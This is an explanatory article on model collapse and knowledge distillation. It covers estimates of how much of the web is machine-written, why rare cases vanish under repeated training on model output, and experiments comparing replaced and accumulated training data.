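# Model collapse and knowledge distillation: how AI models learn from other models, and what that does to the reliability of what they know

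## How models come to learn from other models

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, and people wrote most of the text in the early collections. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, however, models have written a growing share of the web, the largest source of training text. Developers also use models to generate training text on purpose. New models therefore learn partly from the output of older ones.

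Research on the subject focuses mainly on two processes. Model collapse is the degradation of models over successive rounds of training on model output. Rare parts of the original data disappear, and in severe cases the models end up producing gibberish. Knowledge distillation, usually just called distillation, is a standard technique in which engineers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Both processes raise the question of where a finished model got what it appears to know and how far anyone can rely on it. Researchers call data real if people or the physical world produced them, and synthetic if a model did, whether or not they are labeled as synthetic.

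### What a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris", 0.02 to "a", and tiny amounts to tens of thousands of others. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a language model amounts to a probability distribution over text. To generate text, a program samples from that distribution by drawing one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. In this example, it would draw "Paris" about nine times in ten.

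Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in an existing text, the training program takes the probability the model gave the actual next token and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. The test loss is the average loss on real data outside the training set. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

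This calculation does not use any information about who wrote the text or whether it is true. If the examples are samples from another model, lowering the loss brings the new model's distribution closer to that of the old one, including its mistakes and verbal habits.

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from broad data, for example by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller collection chosen for a specific purpose, such as a few thousand example conversations between a shop and its customers.

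The tail of a distribution consists of its rare cases, such as the name of a hamlet that only three web pages mention. Samples tend to miss these cases. A sentence with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing will probably be absent from a sample of a hundred thousand, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that once a model's output leaves such events out, "they will never appear again".

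### When a model knows something

Here, a model "knows" a fact if it answers questions about the fact correctly and keeps doing so when the questioner rewords them.

The condition about rewording is needed because a model can answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy changed only modestly between paraphrases, but individual answers flipped between right and wrong, and mismatch rates reached more than 23%. The models often got at least one wording right, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it unreliably. Models recovered some of that knowledge when they paraphrased the question themselves.

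The length of a request, like its wording, can affect whether a model answers correctly. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's answer to a short factual question with its answer to the same question within a longer request. Two wrong answers, even different ones, suggest that the model lacks the fact, while one right answer and one wrong answer suggest that it stores the fact but fails to retrieve it consistently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that directly determining whether a model truly knows something is inherently hard, and uses inconsistency across paraphrases as a practical signal.

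This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model understands anything. It requires correct answers as well as consistent ones, since a model can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. A model can know a fact in this sense even if it learned it entirely from another model.

### Three routes into the training data

Models can learn from other models by accident when developers train them on web crawls. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes each scan as an open archive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted an average of 2.74 billion page captures per scan between 2019 and 2026, of which about 1.59 billion had at least 500 characters of main text. Developers pretrain models on filtered versions of this archive, which include AI-generated pages.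 They did not choose the models that generated those pages, and many different models may have contributed. As Gal pointed out to Communications of the ACM, users do not post everything a chatbot gives them, so some of what is false or senseless is weeded out before it reaches the web.

Developers also make synthetic data deliberately. They might prompt a model to write mathematics problems with worked solutions, discard the solutions that fail a check, and train on what remains. One reason is that they may run out of new text to train on. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, have predicted that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.

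In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher. A developer who wants a model small enough to run on a phone can collect a large model's answers to many questions and train the small one to reproduce them. With fuller access to the teacher, the developer can train the small model on soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, instead of on a single correct answer.

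Distillation and training on synthetic data overlap. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is both, and people tend to choose the name based on whether the aim was to copy the stronger model or to get more material of a certain kind. Training on a web crawl can also cause some unplanned distillation if the crawl includes enough pages where people have pasted one chatbot's replies.

### How much of the web is machine-written

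Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of how much web content is written at least partly by AI range from 10% to 74%. The highest comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), published by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, put the share at half. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and found about a third. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the Pew Research Center, gave the lowest estimate, 10%. All of these studies used software that detects generated text from statistical patterns in the language, and such software sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

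| Who measured | Sample | What counted as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 900,000 English pages new in April 2025, one per domain | Any detected AI text on the page | 74% |
| Graphite | English articles published January–March 2026 | Article mostly AI-generated, average of three detectors | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly archived in the first half of 2025 | Longest paragraph AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
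| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of all ages and languages, August 2026 crawl | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages of all ages, July 2026 crawl | Detector score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. The 74% includes any page with at least one AI-generated paragraph. Only 2.5% of the pages in that sample were wholly AI-generated, and 71.7% were a mixture. Law also breaks down the mixed pages by how much of the text was AI-generated, but doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all pages or only to the mixed ones. On either reading, between 28% and 39% of the pages were more than 40% AI-generated, which is close to what Dolezal and colleagues found a little later.

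The age of the pages matters as much, because the three higher estimates cover new pages, while the two lower ones cover everything in a crawl, including pages from long before chatbots existed. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, their estimate rose from 10% to 35%. The Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random subset of the web.

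The two studies of whole crawls still disagree. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8%, against Pew's 10% a month earlier, using the same archive and main detector. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also corrected for pages it missed. The detector missed just over a quarter of fully generated English benchmark texts, but correcting for that would raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. The teams also set different thresholds. Pew's flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay's flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, an excess their statistical model then had to remove. A second detector, meant as an independent check on English text, did hardly better than chance on actual webpages. A cautious reading is that models wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of the English pages in a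 mid-2026 crawl, and a third to a half of new ones.

The whole-crawl studies show the share rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew across all languages by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. Graphite finds that the share among new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. These findings can both be right, because Graphite's sample leaves out shop pages, company sites and much else. Even a constant share among new pages also raises the share of the whole web as they replace older ones, although the rise would speed up only with faster turnover or growth in other kinds of page. Some evidence does not depend on detectors. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words rose from about 12 per 10,000 in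 the first half of 2023 to about 26 in the first half of 2026, with most of the rise complete by early 2024. Some of that rise may come from people picking up the words themselves.

These percentages don't measure the synthetic share of any model's training set, because developers filter crawls and give some sources more weight than others, and generated text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-connected domains link to them. In August 2026 the share was 11.6% among the most central domains, such as Wikimedia and large institutions, and 27.5% among the least central, mostly small businesses and personal sites. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore take in less generated text than the average suggests. In the other direction, some paywalled sites, presumably full of human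 writing, block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) noted.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that the generated pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. They found no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy as generated text spread, but their test compared monthly averages over less than three years, so it could easily miss a small effect.

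### Where the 90% and 57% figures come from

Larger numbers circulate widely, but they do not measure what people think they do. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes from the EU's police agency, says that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. It attributes the claim to "experts" and cites one book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes* (2020). Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* checked the book and found a single expert, Victor Riparbelli, head of Synthesia, a company that sells synthetic video. He was forecasting that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of video content in three to five years, and his forecast did not cover text or rest on any measurement.

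The 57% figure comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, for which Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) assembled 6.4 billion sentences that exist on the web in at least two languages. They found that 57.1% of those sentences exist in three or more. Digital Trends' *57 percent of internet may already be AI sludge* misreported this as the share of internet content that AI had generated or translated. The count excludes sentences without any translation, which make up over 90% of the English ones. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT.

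Thompson and colleagues found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced them. In languages with little text online, such translations made up a large fraction of all the text on the web. Machine output was therefore reaching training sets for those languages years before chatbots were common.

### Why the routes are hidden

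Web pages seldom carry a label showing whether a person or a model wrote them. Most lack even a date, and many have no single author because people edit generated drafts and models edit human ones. Detectors are more useful for averages across many pages than for judging individual pages. The Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through two detectors from the same company, one open and one commercial. The detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy cases. On a standard measure that discounts agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61.

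Developers who generate data or distil from a teacher model start with better provenance, the record of where data or something learned came from. That record lasts only as long as someone keeps it attached. If another team copies a file of generated questions and answers into a larger collection without its description, the file looks like any other of its kind.

Training then erases any remaining record of where the text came from. Each example slightly shifts the same parameters, and later examples shift them again. The finished model consists of these parameters and includes no list of the documents it was trained on. When it gives the boiling point of a solvent, nothing in its parameters records whether the figure came from a chemist's handbook or from another model's unverified output.

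## How repeated training on model output loses rare cases

Generated text is rarely labeled, so a developer can train a model on another model's output without noticing, and the new model's output can end up in the next developer's data. Researchers study the effects by deliberately running a simplified version of this loop. They train a model on real data, generate a sample from the model, then discard the real data and train a new model on the sample alone. Each round is called a generation. Keeping the real data changes the outcome, as the next section explains.

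### One turn of the loop

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the subject widely known, describes three errors that can arise in each round of training.

They regard finite sampling as the main source of error. Any limited sample leaves out some of what the model could have produced. This error would disappear if the sample were infinitely large.

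Limited expressiveness means that the model cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts probability in the valley between them, where there may have been no data. Without other sources of error, this error can occur only in the first generation, because every later data set comes from a single bell curve, which the next model can match.

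Imperfect learning means that a good fit exists but the training procedure does not find it. Each generation's errors become part of the training data for the next.

Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, the model starts to lose the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variance. Other researchers define collapse differently, which matters for the disputes in the next section.

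### Why a lost outcome stays lost

Finite sampling is enough to cause both stages, even in a model that has unlimited expressiveness and learns perfectly. One such model counts how often each outcome occurs in its training data and generates outcomes at the same rates. If it gives an outcome probability q, then M independent draws all miss that outcome with probability (1 − q)^M. If that happens, the next model, trained on those draws, gives the outcome a probability of zero, and neither it nor any later model will generate it.

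With q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, the outcome should turn up once on average, and the chance that it never does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The risk of losing it is a little lower in later generations, because an outcome that survives has turned up 1.6 times on average, and the extra copies make it more likely to survive the next round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula that accounts for this. The probability that an outcome expected λ times in the first sample has vanished by generation k is about e^(−λg_k), where g₁ = 1 and each later g_k is 1 − e^(−g_(k−1)). For λ = 1, this gives 37%, 53%, 63%, 69% and 73% over the first five generations.

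The same process hardly affects an outcome with a probability of 10%. It should appear 100 times in 1,000 draws, give or take nine or ten, so its share changes by about one percentage point per generation. Because these changes partly cancel out, the share has typically moved by only about two points after five generations.

Sampling has no bias against rare outcomes. Averaged over many runs, the share of the 0.1% outcome stays at 0.1%, because the runs in which it grows offset those in which it vanishes. But once an outcome's share reaches zero, it stays there. Suppose a hundred different outcomes each have a probability of 0.1%, or 10% in total. After five generations about 73 of them have vanished, but the survivors have taken over their share, so the total is still roughly 10% and checking it alone would not reveal the loss.

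If the loop continues long enough with a fixed sample size, every outcome but one disappears. According to Shumailov and colleagues, each outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability, so the 0.1% outcome has a 99.9% chance of eventually being lost. In March 2025, *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) made a single change to this part of the paper, replacing a wrong symbol in the condition that each generation trains only on the newest model's output.

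Biologists have long used the same mathematics in the Wright–Fisher process, their standard model of how gene variants vanish by chance from a small population. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that the match is exact for a model that copies word frequencies. Neural networks differ somewhat because they give every token at least a tiny probability, including tokens absent from their training data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that networks that do this collapse more slowly than the Wright–Fisher process predicts, and that they also retain variants that never existed in the real data.

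Le (2026) tested the prediction on real books in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* Le trained simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with 30,000 tokens of either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, and ran the loop for 12 generations. About four in five rare words (those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent) disappeared. Perplexity on human text rose 7.7-fold for Darwin and 4.1-fold for Melville. The Wright–Fisher process, without being fitted to the results, predicted the share of rare words remaining at every generation to within three percentage points, so chance omission from the sample explains practically all of the loss of rare words in these simple models.

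Le also trained a small neural network that writes one character at a time, and it did much worse, with only 4% of the rare words remaining after six generations. The network misspelled most rare words in its first generation, so imperfect learning added to the losses from sampling.

### The Gaussian case

Unlike words, which are either present or absent, many kinds of data vary along a scale. For such data, Shumailov and colleagues analyse a Gaussian, the bell curve defined by its mean and variance. A researcher estimates the mean and variance of n numbers, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, and estimates both again from the new numbers.

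Each new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor. The factor averages exactly 1, but the variance still tends to shrink because the factors multiply. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original variance. With 100 numbers per generation, the typical variance falls to a little over a third of the original after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

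The mean, meanwhile, takes a random walk. Each generation shifts it by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Averaged over many runs, the current variance stays at its original value, so the expected squared displacement after k generations is k/n times the original variance, which grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues prove two things about this loop. The fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. (Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another.)

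Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the drifting mean causes the infinite distance, not the vanishing variance. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the variance's contribution to the expected squared distance never exceeds twice the original variance.

As the variance shrinks, the steps of the random walk shrink too, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean eventually settles in any single run. The expected distance still grows because, in a few runs, the variance happens to become very large and moves the mean far away.

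Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, find the same split between the average and the typical run in the variance itself, even when the mean is already known. After T generations, the expected squared error in the variance is (1 + 2/n)^T − 1 times the square of the original variance. For n = 100 and T = 500, it is about 20,000 times that square, although in a typical run the variance has nearly vanished. A developer who trains a single line of models should expect to end with a very narrow curve, centred somewhat away from the truth if the mean is also estimated.

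### The OPT-125m experiment

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model's perplexity on the test articles fell from 115 before fine-tuning to an average of 34 afterwards.

They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave each block to the model as a prompt, and had it write the next 64 tokens. They generated the text with a five-way beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which together made an artificial data set as large as the original. They ran each version of the experiment five times with different random seeds.

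In the version with no original data, each model trained for five passes over the generated text. The models still learned part of the task, but they got worse. The paper gives the performance loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a graph in an earlier version of the paper, in which perplexity rises at first, then falls and levels off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

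In the other version, the researchers put a random 10% of the original data back in at each generation and trained for ten passes. They found only minor degradation.

The text samples were more striking than the numbers. The prompt was a passage about the masons who built medieval parish church towers. The first model, trained on real data, continued with text about church architecture, though the dates were muddled. The next model's output mentioned St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and then another St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the output was a list of languages that something had been translated into, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

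Because the later samples are so repetitive, the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the collapse. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, the perplexity doubled. The models had avoided repetition by choosing less suitable words, and the next models learned from those words.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable the later models' text was. A growing share was text to which the first model gave a high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But a small part was text that the first model would almost never have produced. The later models were losing real rare cases and adding false ones, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

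### What beam search contributes

At each step, beam search extends a fixed number of partial continuations, here five, and keeps the five most probable results. Because it doesn't draw at random, it passes over most unlikely wordings, so the method itself loses some of the tail even before any sampling error. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that beam search produces similar outputs for different prompts and that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it.

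Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the method of choosing words matters. They ran a similar loop on wikitext-2 with two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, and changed only that method. Besides beam search and plain sampling, they tried top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens (here 50), and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

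| Method of choosing words | GPT-2 perplexity, generation 9 | SmolLM2 perplexity, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Plain sampling | 59 | 15 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49 | 22 |
| Top-k sampling | 48 | 19 |

GPT-2 started at a perplexity of 29 and SmolLM2 at 13. With beam search, SmolLM2's perplexity rose to almost seven times its starting value, while with plain sampling it hardly changed. Drayson and colleagues left beam search out of their later experiments because they considered the resulting collapse unrealistic.

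Plain sampling did not solve the problem for GPT-2, whose perplexity doubled. By generation 9, its text was more varied than human writing and hardly resembled it. Its score had dropped from 90 to 7 on a similarity scale where human text scores 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* has a simple explanation for this kind of failure. If 3% of draws land on an implausible token, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-k and nucleus sampling prevent many of these mistakes by cutting off part of the distribution's tail, but this reduces variety.

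Le repeated the OPT-125m experiment with plain sampling and removed the human-written prompts that had fed real text into every generation of the original loop. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, so beam search had worsened the original result but wasn't its cause. The models kept 59% of their rare words, more than the 33% predicted by the Wright–Fisher process. Le attributes this to restarting every generation from OPT-125m's pretrained parameters, which came from training on a much larger body of human text that included those words. Experiments that only fine-tune a model may therefore understate the loss in models trained from scratch on generated text.

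### The same loop with images

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first released in 2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a new model from scratch at each generation. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, an allusion to mad cow disease. The researchers used two types of image generator, StyleGAN2 for photographs of faces and a diffusion model for handwritten digits.

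They judged the images by precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and recall, the share of the real variety that the generator covers. They also calculated an overall distance between the generated and real images.

When each generation sampled without restriction, precision and recall both fell and the distance grew. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generation's faces became more visible with every round. The ten digits started as distinct clusters but drifted away from the real ones and merged, and by generation 10 they were illegible.

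People who generate images usually pick out the best results or adjust a setting so that the generator stays close to its most typical images. When Alemohammad and colleagues adjusted the models in this way, precision went up and the digits stayed legible, but recall fell faster. The digit generator ended up producing practically one version of each digit. The images looked better but the collapse was quicker, much as with beam search in text. This happens in the Gaussian case because sampling each generation from a slightly narrower curve than the one it fitted reduces the variance more than chance alone would.

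### How long it takes

Rare cases can disappear within a few generations, but total collapse, in which only one outcome is left, takes an enormous number of generations. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that in the frequency-copying model, this number is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. They estimate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

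The entropy factor probably overstates the wait when there are very many outcomes. In a Wright–Fisher process, all surviving copies trace back to a single ancestor after about twice as many generations as there are samples, however many variants there were at the start. That is still a very long time for a web-sized sample, so the practical conclusion holds.

For a single word, the wait depends on how often it occurred to begin with. Suresh and colleagues show that the time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text. Their formula gives these chances that a word has vanished:

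| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

Collecting more text does not remove the top row, because it brings in new names, spellings and facts that occur only once, even as it raises the counts of words already there. A fact that appears on a single page is at risk from the first round of training, while one that appears a hundred times on the web should last for many rounds. Shumailov and colleagues add that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups, so the losses would affect those groups more.

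All of this assumes a fixed sample size. Drawing more samples each generation slows the damage, and Xu and colleagues calculate how many more are needed. When a researcher repeatedly estimates the mean of a Gaussian with a known variance, every generation adds an error of one divided by its sample size. The total error grows without limit if the sample size stays constant, and it still does, though more slowly, if the sample size grows linearly. If the sample size doubles each generation, the total never exceeds twice the error of the first estimate from real data. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly to keep the total bounded, and faster still if the estimation method is biased. With doubling, the twentieth generation would need about half a million times as much data as the first.

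### Diffusion models and forecasts of what will vanish

Diffusion models, which generate most of today's synthetic images, have a further source of loss. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. Programmers stop the process slightly before the end because the calculation becomes unstable there, so a trace of noise remains in the image. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this trace is enough to cause drift even if the model learns perfectly from unlimited data.

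In their version of the loop, a fixed fraction of each generation's data is real. If that fraction is 10%, the models converge to a mixture of 10% real data blurred once, 9% blurred twice, 8.1% blurred three times, and so on. They approach this mixture quickly because each generation closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap. The blurring removes fine structure first and leaves the broad shape, so neighbouring humps in the data gradually merge. As the fraction of real data approaches zero, the final mixture approaches pure noise. They also prove that, in the ideal case, the blurring no longer builds up if each generation stops a little closer to the end than the one before and the distance to the end shrinks to zero.

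Real models also make learning errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows how long these errors last when they are small. If half of each generation's data is real, an error from three generations back keeps only about 1.6% of its original weight. If a tenth is real, it keeps 53%. The paper also proves that if every generation adds errors above some fixed size, the models never fully return to the true distribution.

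Developers would like to know in advance which rare cases they will lose, but running every generation of training for every possible mixture of data takes a lot of computing. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) describe a method that takes less in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They train many separate models for one generation each, on data sets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model generates the rare kind. From these results and the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples, they calculate what should happen over six generations. They count a run as a failure if the most typical examples of the rare category fall below half their proper share.

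They finalized their forecasts before running the full loops to check them. With one diffusion model, they predicted failure in 25.6% of runs when they added mild noise to all the generated examples, and in 50.2% when they added stronger noise to a quarter of them. The measured rates were 26.4% and 52.4%. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, it was 16.4 points, because that model's behaviour kept changing between generations in a way that single-generation tests could not capture.

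They also tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, after making bags the rare category. After six generations, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Counting bags alone would not have revealed this loss, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. The added noise had caused pictures of other items to be classified as bags and had made the real bags look less typical.

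## Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

Most of the experiments described so far discard the real data after the first generation, which developers rarely do. A company that trains a new model still has the books and old web crawls it used for the last one, so generated text adds to the real data rather than replacing it. Researchers have therefore compared three ways of training successive models.

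Suppose there are a million real documents and each model generates another million. Under *replace*, the fifth model trains only on the million documents the fourth model generated. Under *accumulate*, it trains on all five million that exist by then, one million of them real. Under *accumulate-then-subsample*, the pool grows in the same way, but each model trains on a random million from it, so the compute needed for training stays constant. The fifth model's sample contains about 200,000 real documents, and the hundredth's contains about 10,000.

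When data accumulate like this, the real share of the pool falls towards zero. Models trained on the whole pool still train on all the real documents, but if each model trains on only a sample of the pool, it gets fewer real documents than the model before it.

### Experiments with accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the replace and accumulate approaches for text, molecules and images. For text they used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data in the text experiment were already synthetic, and much less varied than human writing.

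The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 9 million to 125 million parameters. Each generation began with an untrained model, which made one pass over its data and then generated a dataset as large as the original. Test loss rose for every model size when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. With replacement, the loss rose faster when the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often. By the eighth generation trained on replaced data, the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

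Accumulating data also gives later models more text to learn from, which alone could have explained the result. To check, the researchers discarded the earlier data but had each model generate as much text as the accumulated pool would have held. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so both the old data and the amount of text mattered.

The molecule experiment trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant when synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, most of the damage came in the first generation that trained on it.

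The image results were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and learn to rebuild it, on 200,000 photographs of faces. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the models ended up generating practically a single face. When the data accumulated, the error still rose, although much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues, with a different kind of image model and a much smaller data set, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

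Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added the subsampling regime in *Collapse or Thrive*. They tested all three regimes on Gaussians, kernel density estimates (which put a small bump of probability at each data point) and fine-tuned language models. Models collapsed under replace in every case and remained stable under accumulate. With subsampling, Kazdan and colleagues saw "slow and gradual" degradation. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, write that the loss in this regime appears to stabilise, but they knew of no proof that it does.

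### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression to explain why keeping old data helps. Each example has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². A researcher estimates the weights from T real examples, uses the estimate to generate new labels for the same inputs, adds fresh noise to those labels, and repeats.

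Write ŵₙ for the nth model's estimate and eₙ for the error that the noise in the nth batch of labels causes. Under replace, each model starts from the previous one's estimate and adds its own error:

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If the first model, which trained on real data, has an expected squared error of E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the nth model has an expected squared error of n × E₁.

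Under accumulate, the nth model fits all n batches together. Because the batches share the same inputs, its estimate is simply the average of what each batch would give separately. The first n − 1 batches average ŵₙ₋₁, which is how the previous model got its estimate, and the newest batch gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The new estimate is therefore

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The nth error is weighted by only 1/n, so its square is weighted by 1/n². The total is E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), and the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

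The same reasoning applies to the check on the amount of data. If the nth model trains on n times as many examples as the first, but all of them come from the previous model, it adds an error of E₁/n. The total error is then E₁(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
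| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's.*

Accumulating data limits the error to about 1.64 times E₁, but the synthetic data still make the model worse. After 100 generations, the pool is 100 times as large and the model's error is 63% higher than the first model's. If all those examples had been real, the error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of E₁. The language models did better, since their loss sometimes fell. This may be because a single pass over the stories left them with more to learn, and later models trained for more steps.

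### A floor that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also used linear regression in *Strong Model Collapse*, but found that synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model even if only 1% of the data are synthetic.

Their setting has no loop. Real labels follow the true weights w, and synthetic labels follow slightly different weights, w + δ. A researcher pools the two kinds and fits one model, without marking which examples are which. If a share p of the pool is synthetic, then with enough data the fitted weights approach the average:

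(1 − p)w + p(w + δ) = w + pδ

The remaining squared error is p²δ², where δ² is the average squared gap between the real and synthetic labels. More data reduces the error from random noise but does not change this part if p stays the same.

The floor can be very low. Suppose a model predicts house prices and the synthetic prices are typically off by $20,000. The floor is then a typical error of $200 if 1% of the examples are synthetic, and $2,000 if 10% are. The squared error is one ten-thousandth of the squared error in the synthetic prices in the first case, and one hundredth in the second.

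Such a floor matters only once the other errors are small. The error from noise is roughly σ²d/n for n examples and d input variables. If the noise is as large as the gap δ, this error equals the floor at about 1/p² examples per input variable, or 10,000 when the synthetic share p is 1% and 100 when it is 10%. A small experiment could easily miss the effect, but a developer relying on ever larger data sets would eventually run into it.

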